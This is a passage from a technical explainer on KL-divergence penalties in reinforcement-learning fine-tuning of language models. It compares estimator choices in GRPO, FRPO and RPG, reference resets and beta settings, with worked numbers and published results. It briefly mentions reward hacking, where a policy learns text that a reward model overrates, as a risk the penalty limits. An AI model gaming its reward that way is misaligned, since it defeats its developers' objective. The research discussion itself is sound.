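| 10 times as high | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
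| twice as high | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| the same | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| half | 2 | −0.69 | −1 |
| a tenth | 10 | −2.30 | −9 |
| a hundredth | 100 | −4.61 | −99 |

Liu and colleagues call this asymmetry pathological. GRPO's coefficient never exceeds 1 for a token that the policy overuses, but it grows in proportion to δ for a token that the policy has almost stopped using. With DeepSeek's β of 0.04, the penalty contributes a push of 3.96 when the policy samples a token at a hundredth of its reference probability. In a group where half the answers are correct, the normalised rewards are only +1 and −1.

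They conclude that k3 in the loss is a weaker penalty late in training, when the policy gives its favourite tokens more probability than the reference did. The table seems to show this, but it compares raw coefficients, and a constant added to every coefficient changes nothing on average. A fairer comparison is the average gradient on a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For the two penalties it is

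- reverse KL: π_θ × (log(π_θ/π_ref) − KL), with KL the reverse KL of the whole distribution
- GRPO's term: π_θ − π_ref

and neither is always larger. Three cases show the range:

| | Reverse KL | GRPO's term |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (0.9, 0.1), reference (0.5, 0.5) | 0.198 | 0.400 |
| Policy (0.99, 0.01), reference (0.5, 0.5) | 0.045 | 0.490 |
| A token at 0.1 that the reference gives one in a million | 1.05 | 0.10 |

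When the policy drops a token that has high probability under the reference, GRPO's term pulls harder than reverse KL, about eleven times harder by the second row. But almost all of that pull comes from the rare samples of the dropped token. At (0.99, 0.01), 37% of batches of 100 tokens contain no B, and in those batches GRPO's pull is weaker than reverse KL's (0.005 against 0.007). When the policy adopts a token that has almost no probability under the reference, GRPO's term is ten times weaker on average, and more samples don't change that. This last case is the one that matters for gibberish that a reward model scores highly, so Liu and colleagues are right about the weakness where it is most dangerous.

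For runs where stability matters most, they also suggest a bounded alternative from the MiniMax-01 model. It minimises half the squared difference between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, summed over the vocabulary. Its gradient coefficient is π_θ − π_ref, which always lies between −1 and 1, so it avoids very large updates, but it ignores the ratio between the two probabilities. A token with probability 0.1 under the policy has a coefficient of about 0.1 whether its reference probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. For the two-token policy, the gradient is 0.072, roughly a third of the reverse KL gradient.

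### Bug, approximation or missing weight

The papers describe GRPO's term in three ways that sound incompatible.

Tang and Munos call it a bug that produces a forward KL penalty, and they found it in other papers and in open-source training code. Liu and colleagues describe it as a first-order approximation of reverse KL. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe k3 as reverse KL itself, in an "unnormalised" form, and fault GRPO for omitting an importance weight.

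Tang and Munos, and later Zhang and Ba, list the paper by Zhang and colleagues among those that identify the term as forward KL. In the published version of that paper, Zhang and colleagues criticize GRPO for omitting the weight.

A single identity connects the three accounts:

−log δ = (1 − δ) + k3.

Rearranging the definition of k3 gives −log δ = (1 − δ) + k3, where −log δ is the correct reverse KL coefficient and 1 − δ is the coefficient that GRPO uses. For A, the values are 0.588 = 0.444 + 0.143, allowing for rounding, and for B they are −1.609 = −4 + 2.391.

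The average of (1 − δ) ∇log π_θ over the policy's samples is exactly the forward KL gradient, however far the policy has moved.

GRPO's coefficient, 1 − δ, can be read as a first-order approximation of −log δ near δ = 1. The remaining terms of the expansion are ½(δ − 1)² − ⅓(δ − 1)³ + ⋯, which Liu and colleagues count as the coefficient's bias. These terms sum to k3, which is never negative, so the bias is never negative either. It is tiny while the two models nearly agree, which fits the earlier finding that the two directions of KL agree there.

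An unnormalised KL extends the definition to functions whose totals needn't be 1 by adding the difference between the totals, Σπ_ref − Σπ_θ, to the usual sum. For ordinary probabilities this difference is zero, and estimating it from samples gives δ − 1, the term that k3 adds to k1. So k3 is the same as the unnormalised reverse KL, as Zhang and colleagues say. Their derivation starts with samples from an older policy, which is also the reference in their set-up, so each sample's estimate needs a weight w = π_θ/π_old.

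The weight w equals 1 on fresh samples, but its derivative is not zero, so leaving it out changes the gradient. Differentiating w × k3 by the product rule gives w(1 − δ + k3) ∇log π_θ, which by the identity is the correct −log δ ∇log π_θ when w is 1. Leaving out the weight removes the k3 in the brackets, which is the score function half of the gradient, the same half that automatic differentiation omits.

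The accounts agree on the mathematics and disagree only about what the designers intended. If they intended a reverse KL penalty, which Shah and colleagues also take to be GRPO's objective, then the term is a bug. The stated reason for using k3, that it estimates KL without bias, supports that reading because it isn't an argument for forward KL. But a developer who wants a forward KL penalty on next-token choices can use the same line of code on purpose, and some of the earlier experiments favoured forward KL. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its gentler pull on overused tokens might be useful in some settings.

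Under either reading, the average of k3 in a training log estimates reverse KL, while the optimiser is reducing forward KL. For the two-token policy, reverse KL is 0.368 and forward KL is 0.511. The two can move in opposite directions when the policy stops sampling some tokens and starts sampling others, so the logged value can be misleading.

### Formulas with the right value and the right gradient

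Zhang and Ba compare estimators by both their value and their gradient and find that k1, k2 and k3, differentiated in the loss, each fail on one of the two. k1 and k3 have the right average value but the wrong gradient, and k2 has the right gradient but the wrong value. Their repair uses a factor r = π_θ/stop-gradient(π_θ). Its value is always 1, so it leaves the estimate unchanged, but its derivative is ∇log π_θ, so it restores the missing half. They propose two reverse KL formulas with it:

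- **K3++** is r × k3. It reports k3's value and has the coefficient −log δ, for the reason just given.
- **K4** is r × stop-gradient(−log δ). It reports k1's value and has the same coefficient.

Both therefore train the policy identically, and on a single choice they match k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss. They differ only in the logged value, which is less noisy for k3 while the policy is close to the reference.

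The exact KL between two next-token distributions needs no such factor. Summing over the whole vocabulary involves no sampling, so the formula contains all the dependence on θ and automatic differentiation finds the full gradient. The exact token-level KL can therefore go directly into the loss.

Zhang and Ba's top-k version, which sums exactly over the most likely tokens and samples one of the others, falls in between and needs a correction. Differentiating π_θ log(π_θ/π_ref) gives ∇π_θ × (log(π_θ/π_ref) + 1). Over the whole vocabulary the + 1 terms cancel because the probabilities sum to 1, but over a few dozen tokens they leave a gradient that would push down the total probability of those tokens regardless of the reference. For example, with a policy of (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), a reference of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and an exact sum over the first token only, the leftover gradient on that token's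 logit is 0.09, compared with a true gradient of 0.159. Zhang and Ba subtract a term whose value is zero and whose gradient equals the leftover.

Forward KL needs the same care. Deducting its plain estimate, δ log δ, from the reward pushes the two-token policy the wrong way, as the example from He and colleagues' test showed. Differentiating the same estimate in the loss gives 1.154, nearly three times the true 0.400, so neither placement works alone. Zhang and Ba's K5 repairs it with

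stop-gradient(δ) × log δ + log r.

K5's value is δ log δ, which averages to forward KL, and its gradient coefficient is 1 − δ, the same as for k3 in the loss. A run with K5 makes exactly the same updates as one with GRPO's KL term, but it logs the divergence that those updates reduce.

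## Whole responses and samples from an older policy

The six combinations, and the repaired formulas such as K4 and K5, give gradients for a single token sampled from the current policy. But a response is a sequence of tokens, and each one changes the text from which the policy predicts the next. The responses in a training batch also often come from a version of the policy that is several updates old. Because of either difference, a formula that is exact for a single token from the current policy can be wrong in training.

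### A token's own divergence and its effect on later ones

Write ℓ_t for the log ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) of the token at position t, given the text before it. This is the token's k1. Tang and Munos derive the gradient of the sequence-level reverse KL as follows:

1. Treat the whole response as one choice. Its log ratio is the sum of every ℓ_t, and its ∇log π_θ is the sum of every token's ∇log π_θ(y_t). The gradient is the average of the product of these two sums.
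2. Multiply out the product and drop every term that pairs a token with the log ratio of an earlier token. By the zero-mean identity such terms average to zero, just as rewards from before an action do. This removes almost half of the terms.
3. What remains is E[Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) ∇log π_θ(y_t)], where T is the last position.
4. Split the bracket into ℓ_t and the rest. The ℓ_t part averages to the gradient of the token-level KL at position t, with the preceding text held fixed. The rest measures how choosing y_t changes the divergence at later positions.

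A per-token loss produces only the ℓ_t part. The code computes k2 for each token, sums the results and differentiates, but automatic differentiation treats the preceding text as a fixed input. Computing the exact token-level KL at every position doesn't help, because the missing part concerns how often the policy reaches each position.

A two-token response shows the difference. The first token is A or B, and the policy and the reference both assign probability 0.5 to each. The two models give the same distribution for the second token after A, but after B their distributions differ by a reverse KL of 2 nats. The sequence-level KL is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 nat, and choosing B less often would lower it.

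| First token | Its own ℓ | Average ℓ of the second token | Coefficient, per-token loss | Average coefficient, summed k1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The gradient of the summed k1 with respect to z, the log odds of A, is 0.5 × (−0.5) × 2 = −0.5, so a step that lowers the penalty makes A more likely. The per-token loss has zero gradient with respect to z. It pulls the second token back towards the reference after B but does not discourage B.

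This matters when the reward keeps the second token's distribution from changing. Suppose responses that start with B earn 0.2 more than those that start with A, and β is 0.1. The penalty for the 2 nats is then 0.2, which cancels the extra reward, so the sequence-level optimum leaves A and B at 50% each. With a per-token loss, the first token converges to 88% B.

The missing part is zero when a choice has no effect on later divergence. In the earlier example of independent A-or-B choices, the later log ratios have the same average whatever the first token was, so the two gradients are equal.

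### Where k2 in the loss stops matching k1 in the reward

Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward give the same gradient, but a footnote limits the proof to a response modelled as a single action. For a real response of many tokens, k2 can be computed in two ways that give different results.

A policy that gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1 samples the response A then B, with log ratios of 0.588 and −1.609. Squaring the log ratio of the whole response and halving it gives both tokens a gradient coefficient of −1.02, the sum of the two ratios. Averaged over sampled responses, this gives the full sequence-level gradient. Computing k2 token by token gives each token its own log ratio as the coefficient, 0.588 for A and −1.609 for B, and the average is the partial gradient.

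PPO with k1 in the reward behaves like the whole-response version. It deducts each token's k1 from the reward at that token, and a token's advantage includes later rewards, so the first token's advantage reflects both its own k1 and that of later tokens. (In practice, PPO estimates part of the sum of later rewards with its value network.) The equivalence therefore holds for whole responses and for tokens that don't affect later divergence, but it fails for the per-token k2 loss that a developer is likely to write.

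### What GRPO's term does to a whole response

For forward KL, the sequence-level gradient is just the sum of the token-level forward KL gradients over text sampled from the reference. It has no second part because θ doesn't affect that text.

GRPO's k3 loss uses the same token-level gradients but averages them over text sampled from the policy, so it gives little weight to text that the policy now rarely generates. If the policy has cut an opening token's probability from 50% to 1%, the disagreement after that token gets a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.5. Tang and Munos conclude that the term isn't part of the gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. It also isn't the gradient of the token-level forward KL averaged over the policy's own text, though it resembles it, because that gradient would include the policy's effect on which text is sampled. GRPO's penalty is therefore exactly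 a forward KL penalty for the next token, but only loosely one for a whole response.

### Adding later divergence to each token's weight

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* restores the missing part in a method called Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization, or FRPO. For each response:

1. Compute the usual normalised GRPO advantage from the checker's rewards.
2. At each token, add up the log ratios from that token to the end of the response.
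3. Subtract β times that sum from the advantage, and treat the result as a constant.
4. Use it as the token's weight in the clipped PPO objective.

The change takes about ten lines of code and no extra passes through either model.

Papers disagree on the order of steps 1 and 3. Liu and colleagues recommend subtracting the KL before any normalisation, because rescaling the reward alone changes the trade-off that β was meant to set. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* recommends normalising first, arguing that normalisation is part of GRPO's objective. If p is the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly, dividing by the standard deviation turns the gradient of p into the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, which is larger by a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO scales the reward by this factor, which varies by prompt, and would scale the KL by it too if the KL were subtracted first.

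Each side's position follows from the objective it has in mind, but GRPO's small groups give a practical reason to normalise before deducting the penalty. Suppose all five responses in a group are wrong and their summed log ratios are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. With β = 0.01, the deductions run from 0.03 to 0.07. Normalising them cancels β and gives advantages from +1.41 to −1.41, as large as those for a mixture of right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues warn of the same amplification for rewards that differ by only 0.00002. This amplification may partly explain why GRPO with KL in the reward collapsed at all three model sizes in the FRPO experiments.

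Those experiments trained three Qwen3 models on about 12,000 maths problems. The table gives the plain average of Pass@16 over six test sets.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, KL in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

FRPO is clearly ahead at 30B, where it also kept entropy higher and drifted less. Its lead is small at 1.7B, and it is behind at 4B, where its average accuracy per answer was lower than with KL in the loss on all six test sets.

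The 30B result doesn't isolate the effect of the later-divergence term, because FRPO also changes the estimator and greatly strengthens the penalty. If the policy is at (0.55, 0.45) against a reference of (0.5, 0.5) for 1,000 tokens, the summed log ratio at the first token averages 5 nats, while a single token's log ratio is about 0.1 in magnitude. At the same β, FRPO's deduction for an early token is therefore about fifty times as large as a per-token penalty's.

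### k3 inside the sum

The FRPO paper explains that it uses k1 by default because k3 is never negative, so a sum of k3 values can only lower a token's weight. A sum of k1 values can also raise the weight of a token that leads back towards text the reference prefers.

That explanation is incomplete, because at later positions the two sums have the same average and k3 is much less noisy. For the 1,000 tokens above, both sums average 5 nats, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for k1 and 0.02 for k3. The problem is at the token's own position, where k3 has the same faults as k3 in the reward. In the two-step example, k3 would correctly discourage B but wouldn't fix the 2-nat disagreement after it.

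The paper's own formula for a k3 penalty avoids the problem by using −log δ for the current token and k3 only for the later ones, but the k3 variant in its experiments used k3 for every token. Even so, on the 1.7B model that variant scored about the same as k1 on the six-test average (52.4 against 52.2), although the training curves favoured k1. Subtracting a baseline, the batch's average KL per token times the number of tokens left, lowered the k3 score to 47.9. The paper attributes this to the baseline being crude. A baseline also can't restore the sign of the token's own term.

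With k3-style estimates, forward KL scored 47.8 on the same average, against 52.4 for reverse KL. The paper's explanation is that forward KL keeps the policy more random than is useful for maths. Another possibility is that a forward estimate pushes the policy away from the reference when it is used as a constant in a token's weight, as in the test by He and colleagues. The result is therefore weak evidence about which direction of KL works better.

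### Samples from an older policy

The gradients so far assume that the current policy generated the samples. PPO breaks this assumption by making several passes over each batch, and even a single pass can break it if the batch is split into smaller updates. In the FRPO runs, the policy answered 256 prompts and then trained on 64 of them at a time, so by the fourth update the responses came from a policy three updates old. Asynchronous systems keep generating responses while other processors train, so their samples can be even older.

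The standard correction is the importance weight w = π_θ/π_old, which makes the average over old samples equal to the average over new ones. PPO applies it to the reward term, but GRPO does not apply it to its KL term.

Suppose the policy was at (0.8, 0.2) when it wrote the batch and is now at (0.9, 0.1), with the reference at (0.5, 0.5). The weights are 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B. The average gradients on the log odds of A are:

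| Penalty | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| k2 in the loss | 0.198 | 0.337 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | 0.756 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | −0.100 |

Without the weights, the k2 and k3 gradients are much too large here, because the old batch contains twice as many Bs as it should. If the older policy had instead been at (0.95, 0.05), the k2 gradient would be 0.128, which is too small. k1 in the loss is also no longer harmless, because it lowers the probability of whatever the batch contains. This moves the policy away from the older one and, in this case, further from the reference.

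Liu and colleagues correct the KL term by moving it inside the clipped objective:

1. Replace the estimate with its gradient coefficient, and treat that as a constant.
2. Subtract β times the coefficient from the reward signal. Call the result A.
3. Maximise the smaller of w × A and clip(w) × A, where clip(w) keeps the weight within, say, 0.8 and 1.2.
4. On each further pass over the batch, recompute the coefficient from the current policy, but keep π_old as the denominator of w.

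As a side effect, clipping now limits the penalty too. If a token's reward outweighs its penalty and its probability has already risen by 20% since sampling, the clipped objective has no gradient for that token, while a separate KL loss would still pull its probability back.

Liu and colleagues also offer a version that clips the reward and KL terms separately, but its formula has a mistake. It subtracts the smaller of the two KL values, which reverses the effect of the clip. For an overused token with a coefficient of 0.588, the penalty stops acting once w exceeds 1.2, when it is most needed, and keeps lowering the token's probability without limit once w is below 0.8. Subtracting the larger value fixes this. Their experiments used only fresh samples, so they tested neither version.

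### RPG: a penalty towards the policy that wrote the batch

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives the weights for both directions in a framework called regularised policy gradient, or RPG. The reference is the policy that generated the current batch, and the training code periodically replaces it with the latest policy. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round of training, but doesn't hold it to its starting point. Using this reference also saves memory, because the code can store the old probabilities and keep only one model on the processors during training.

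With that reference, w is the only ratio needed. The coefficients that multiply ∇log π_θ for a sample are:

- Reverse KL: w × (R − β log w)
- Forward KL: w × R − β(w − 1)

The forward penalty isn't multiplied by w because its reference is the older policy that generated the batch, so the samples already come from the right distribution. This doesn't hold for a forward KL towards the starting model, which needs samples from the starting model.

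Large values of w still make training noisy, so RPG clips w to between 0.8 and 1.28 when the advantage is positive, and caps the push when it is negative. The runs trained Qwen3-4B for 400 updates. The scores below are for the versions of RPG that treat the whole weight as a constant. They are average accuracies, measured at the end of training, on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

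| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| DAPO | 54.4 | 44.7 |
| RPG, forward KL | 59.1 | 48.3 |
| RPG, reverse KL | 57.1 | 50.7 |

The reverse KL run's best checkpoint scored 52% on AIME 2025, compared with 47% for the developer's own instruction-tuned model of the same size. The advantage is less clear elsewhere. In runs with shorter responses, DAPO scored 51.6% on OlympiadBench, a much larger test with 674 problems, ahead of both forward KL (50.7%) and reverse KL (46.7%). With a different starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no version of RPG led consistently.

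These results are poor evidence for the corrected KL weight. No run changed that weight alone, and the RPG runs also used DAPO's methods for selecting prompts and discouraging overlong answers. With β at 0.0001 and w at 1.28, the reverse KL changes a sample's coefficient by only about 0.00003, while the reward part is usually a sizeable fraction of 1. The gains more likely come from the clipping and the other training details.

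### Why whole-response weights are rare

Token-level weights correct for changes in how often the policy chooses a token after a given text, but not for changes in how often it produces that text. In the two-step example, suppose the policy opened with B half the time when the batch was sampled and now does so 12% of the time. If the second token has only a token-level weight, second tokens that follow B are still counted about four times too often.

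The exact correction multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a response, and the product w quickly becomes too variable to use as responses get longer. Suppose each token is an independent choice between two options, and the probability of one option has risen from 0.5 to 0.55 since sampling. The average of w² is then 1.01 for one token, 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens, so roughly 21,000 old responses of 1,000 tokens would carry as much information as one fresh response. A typical response of that length would have a weight of about 0.007, and a very few would have enormous weights. GRPO groups contain perhaps 5 to 16 responses, far too few for this correction to work at that length.

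Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest clipping the ratio for the whole response, because clipping each token's ratio can be too conservative. That can work when the policy has barely changed. In the 1,000-token example, only about 1 response in 70 would have a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, so almost every response would be clipped or have very little weight.

### A penalty that needs no weights at the optimum

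Tang and Munos point to earlier work showing that penalizing the squared log ratio of the whole response keeps the optimal policy unchanged whichever distribution the samples come from. The reason is that the formula for the reverse KL optimum, π\*, can be rearranged to show that R(y) − β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, it is 0.634 for A, B and C.

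When the loss combines the reward's policy gradient with whole-response k2, the coefficient for each response is R(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) minus a baseline. If the baseline is the batch average of that quantity, every coefficient is zero at π\*, whichever responses the batch contains and however old they are. Stale samples can therefore affect the path and speed of training, but they don't change the optimum.

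The guarantee holds only if the policy can represent π\*, and it doesn't extend to k2 computed token by token. Computing k2 over whole responses also brings back the noise of long sums, since every token in a response receives the same coefficient, built from a log ratio that can vary by several nats between responses.

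## Setting how tightly the policy is held

For a single token, the penalties that work give one of two gradient coefficients. Putting k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss gives −log δ, and putting k3 in the loss gives 1 − δ. The code multiplies the coefficient by β. How closely the policy stays to its reference also depends on how the code adds up tokens, how it scales rewards, and whether the reference changes during training.

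### How much reward it takes to move a token

Suppose training has raised one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 and lowered another's from 0.5 to 0.005. Each coefficient applies only when the policy samples the token, so the table also shows the coefficient multiplied by the policy's probability for that token.

| | Raised, 0.001 to 0.9 | Lowered, 0.5 to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| −log δ | 6.8 | −4.6 |
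| 1 − δ | 1.0 | −99 |
| −log δ × probability | 6.1 | −0.02 |
| (1 − δ) × probability | 0.90 | −0.50 |

After weighting, k3 in the loss still looks about seven times weaker on the raised token and about twenty times stronger on the lowered one. The comparison for the raised token is misleading because, as before, the effect depends on the difference between a token's coefficient and that of its alternatives. When the raised token is at 0.9, the other tokens together have fallen from 0.999 to 0.1. Their δ is 9.99, so their coefficient, 1 − δ, is −8.99, which is 10.0 below the raised token's.

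The policy stops moving when β times this difference equals the reward gap, meaning how much more the responses with the token earn than those without it. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, these are the gaps that hold a token at its new probability:

| Change in the token's probability | −log δ | 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 4.7β | 1.1β |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 6.9β | 2.0β |
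| 0.001 to 0.9 | 9.1β | 10.0β |
| 0.001 to 0.99 | 11.5β | 99.9β |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | −2.2β | −4.4β |
| 0.5 to 0.005 | −5.3β | −99.5β |

Under reverse KL (−log δ), a rare token needs a sizeable reward gap to become common, but little more to become nearly certain. Under the k3 loss (1 − δ), it needs a smaller gap to become common, but the required gap then grows without limit as the alternatives disappear. At DeepSeek's β of 0.04, raising a token from a reference probability of 0.1% to 50% requires responses containing it to score 0.08 higher with the k3 loss and 0.28 higher with reverse KL. That favours reverse KL when a learned reward might overrate strange text, and the k3 loss when the main worry is lost variety.

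### Summing or averaging over tokens

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual RLHF arrangement, in which the reward model scores a response once, at the end, and the KL penalty applies to every token. The total deduction is therefore the sum of the per-token penalties. If the KL averages 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the sum is 10 nats, and a β of 0.05 lowers the reward by 0.5. If the code uses the average instead of the sum, the reward falls by only 0.0005.

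A summed penalty also grows with length. At 5,000 tokens, the same drift per token gives a penalty of 2.5, which is more than the reward for a correct answer when rewards are 0 or 1, so the policy does better by writing less or by hardly changing. Penalizing the average per token removes that incentive but creates an incentive to dilute a large departure by adding text that the reference would also have written.

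In a GRPO-style loss, averaging the KL term over tokens does not by itself weaken the penalty. Zhang and Ba average both the KL term and the policy-gradient term over tokens. For a 1,000-token response, this divides both by 1,000 and leaves their balance unchanged. Each token's advantage still competes with β times that token's own coefficient, so the gaps in the table hold at any length. The penalty becomes 1,000 times weaker only if the code averages the KL term and sums the policy-gradient term. Anyone copying a β from another codebase needs to check whether it averages or sums each term.

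Zhang and Ba argue that reasoning models need the token-level form because their responses are long and their rewards are reliable. In their test on questions that need a search engine, WARP, an earlier method that adds a whole-response KL to the reward, averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO and 34.8% for GRPO with a moving reference. WARP also has a moving reference, so the reference can't explain its low score. Some of the gap may come from the penalty's strength, since at any given β a summed penalty holds a long response much more tightly.

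### Scaling the rewards

β only has a meaning relative to the size of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that size in advance by shifting and scaling their reward model so that its scores for the reference's text had mean 0 and variance 1.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, a KL term in the loss has less weight, relative to the reward, on prompts that the model rarely solves. When one response in sixteen is correct, the penalty has about half the weight it has when half the responses are correct.

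If every response in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and only the KL term affects the update. It pulls the policy back towards the reference on a problem the policy has already solved, until mistakes reappear. DAPO avoids this by dropping prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, which also removes the penalty from those prompts.

When the penalty is in the reward, the code rescales the two together, so β keeps its meaning except when all the rewards are equal, as in the earlier example of five wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest a floor on the standard deviation, perhaps 0.1, which would reduce the largest advantage in that example from 1.41 to 0.2. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, avoids the problem by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so β means the same thing on every prompt.

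### β in published recipes

Published values of β differ by a factor of thousands, and so do the quantities they multiply.

| | β | Penalty | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.1 and 0.03 | k1 in the reward, summed over up to 75 tokens | starting model |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | k3 in the loss | starting model, replaced between rounds |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.5 | k2 or k3 in the loss | starting model |
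| Zhang and Ba | 0.001 | token-level KL in the loss | slowly moving average |
| NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) | 0.0001 | k3 in the loss | reset from time to time |

The k3 losses can be compared by how far a single sampled token's probability must fall below its reference value before its penalty matches a normalised reward of 1. The probability must fall to a third of the reference value at a β of 0.5, to 1/26 at 0.04, to about 1/1,000 at 0.001, and to about 1/10,000 at 0.0001. With −log δ and a β of 0.0001, the ratio would have to reach e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a value no single token ever reaches.

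A weak penalty can still affect choices that don't change the reward, because their advantages average to zero and the penalty is the only consistent influence on them. When one choice clearly earns more reward, a β of 0.0001 barely slows the policy's shift toward it.

Liu and colleagues' tests show that a penalty can also be too strong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems for about 200 steps. Without a penalty, its average score over a set of maths tests rose from 19.0 to 41.4. With a β of 0.5, it reached only about 30, whether they used k2 or k3. On general-knowledge tests, the model scored 15.4 before training, 54.1 after training without a penalty, and about 25 after training with one. The starting model was the reference, so in this case the penalty kept the policy close to a weak model. They tested only one β, so the results are evidence against that strength rather than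 against penalties in general.

### Aiming for a KL instead of a β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose the distance and let the code find β. After each measurement of the KL, the controller works as follows:

1. Compute the relative error, e = (KL − target) / target.
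2. Limit e to between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1e.

With a target of 10 nats, a measured KL of 11 raises β by 1%, and a KL of 12 or more raises it by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double, so noisy measurements can't change it much. The KL is zero at the start of training, so β falls by 2% per update until the KL reaches 8 nats. The target is therefore a distance the controller pushes the policy to reach, not only an upper limit.

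"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" set the KL target at 10 nats for positive text and 6 nats for descriptive text. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets allow about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, 10 nats would be 0.01 per token, so a per-token target is easier to interpret when response lengths vary.

A KL target sets how far the policy moves from the reference, but not how much reward it gains for that distance. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward available at each KL by reweighting samples from the reference by exp(R/β). Their policies were still well short of that reward after two million training continuations, although longer training closed most of the gap. Allowing a larger KL raised the reward and made the text less natural. Liu and colleagues recommend updating β outside the gradient calculation and separately from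 reward normalisation, since changing β and normalising rewards both alter the balance between reward and penalty.

### Resetting the reference

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training with verifiable rewards against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) addresses this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resetting the optimiser.

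Under reverse KL, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(R/β). If the policy reaches that optimum and becomes the new reference, the next stage multiplies by exp(R/β) again. After n such stages the total factor is exp(nR/β), the same as for a single stage with a coefficient of β/n. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, the wrong answer's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.169 in the first stage and to 0.027 in the second, which matches a single stage at β = 0.25. Each reset therefore loosens the penalty, with no limit on the total distance from the original reference.

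In practice, resetting the reference differs from lowering β because each stage is a limited move from a model that the developer can test before making it the new reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that resets did better than gradually lowering β. On a summarisation task, resets led training to flatter regions, where small changes in the parameters alter the reward less and the reward model was more accurate.

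*Scaling Up RL* describes how NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with resets, replacing the reference policy and clearing the optimiser's state when validation scores dropped or stopped improving. Near the end of the first run, the scores became unstable and fell, then improved again after a reset with all other settings unchanged. This is the report's cleanest evidence that resets help, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the restarted optimiser. Later resets coincided with new data, changed rewards or more samples per prompt, so the final gains over the starting model (14.7% on maths, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles) can't be attributed to resets alone.

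The penalty did not prevent every failure. In the third run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and didn't stop. The team fixed this by penalising unfinished responses in the reward.

Accounts differ on which KL estimator ProRL used. Liu and colleagues say it used k2 in the loss, while the survey gives it GRPO's coefficient, which comes from k3. *Scaling Up RL* prints the k3 formula. The choice can change the penalty's effect substantially. At a β of 0.0001, when the policy samples a token at 1/10,000 of its reference probability, the penalty's gradient with respect to that token's log-probability has a magnitude of about 1 with k3 and about 0.0009 with k2.

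Resetting the reference also hides how far the policy has moved from the initial model, because the logged KL returns to zero while the policy stays the same. Lambert describes a 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which forgetting of earlier tasks closely followed the KL from the initial model, measured on prompts from the new task (R² = 0.96). If forgetting is a concern, a run with resets also needs a separate measurement of the KL from the initial model.

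### A reference that follows slowly

Zhang and Ba replace the jumps with an exponential moving average. After every ten training steps, the code updates the reference's parameters to

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

with η = 0.99. If the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by about 1,000 steps of movement. The memory needed doesn't change, because a fixed reference takes up the same space.

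They analyse the gap between the two models for small changes, assuming a steady reward gradient and a reference update at every step. Let α be the learning rate, g the reward gradient in some direction of parameter space, and λ the curvature, which measures how quickly the KL grows in that direction. The gap settles at

α g / ((1 − η) + αβλ).

With a fixed reference (η = 1), the gap settles at g/(βλ), where the penalty cancels the reward gradient and the policy stops moving. With η below 1, the policy keeps moving at a fraction (1 − η) / ((1 − η) + αβλ) of its unpenalised speed. For η = 0.99, that fraction is one half when αβλ is 0.01 and one tenth when it is 0.09. A penalty with a moving reference therefore slows the policy most in the directions that change the model's output most. Raising η widens the gap and increases the KL unless the developer also raises β or lowers the learning rate.

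In this analysis, training is also unstable if αβλ exceeds 1 + η for the largest λ, because the policy then overshoots the reference by more each time. The actual runs used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step, so the formulas are a guide to the direction of each effect rather than a way to calculate settings.

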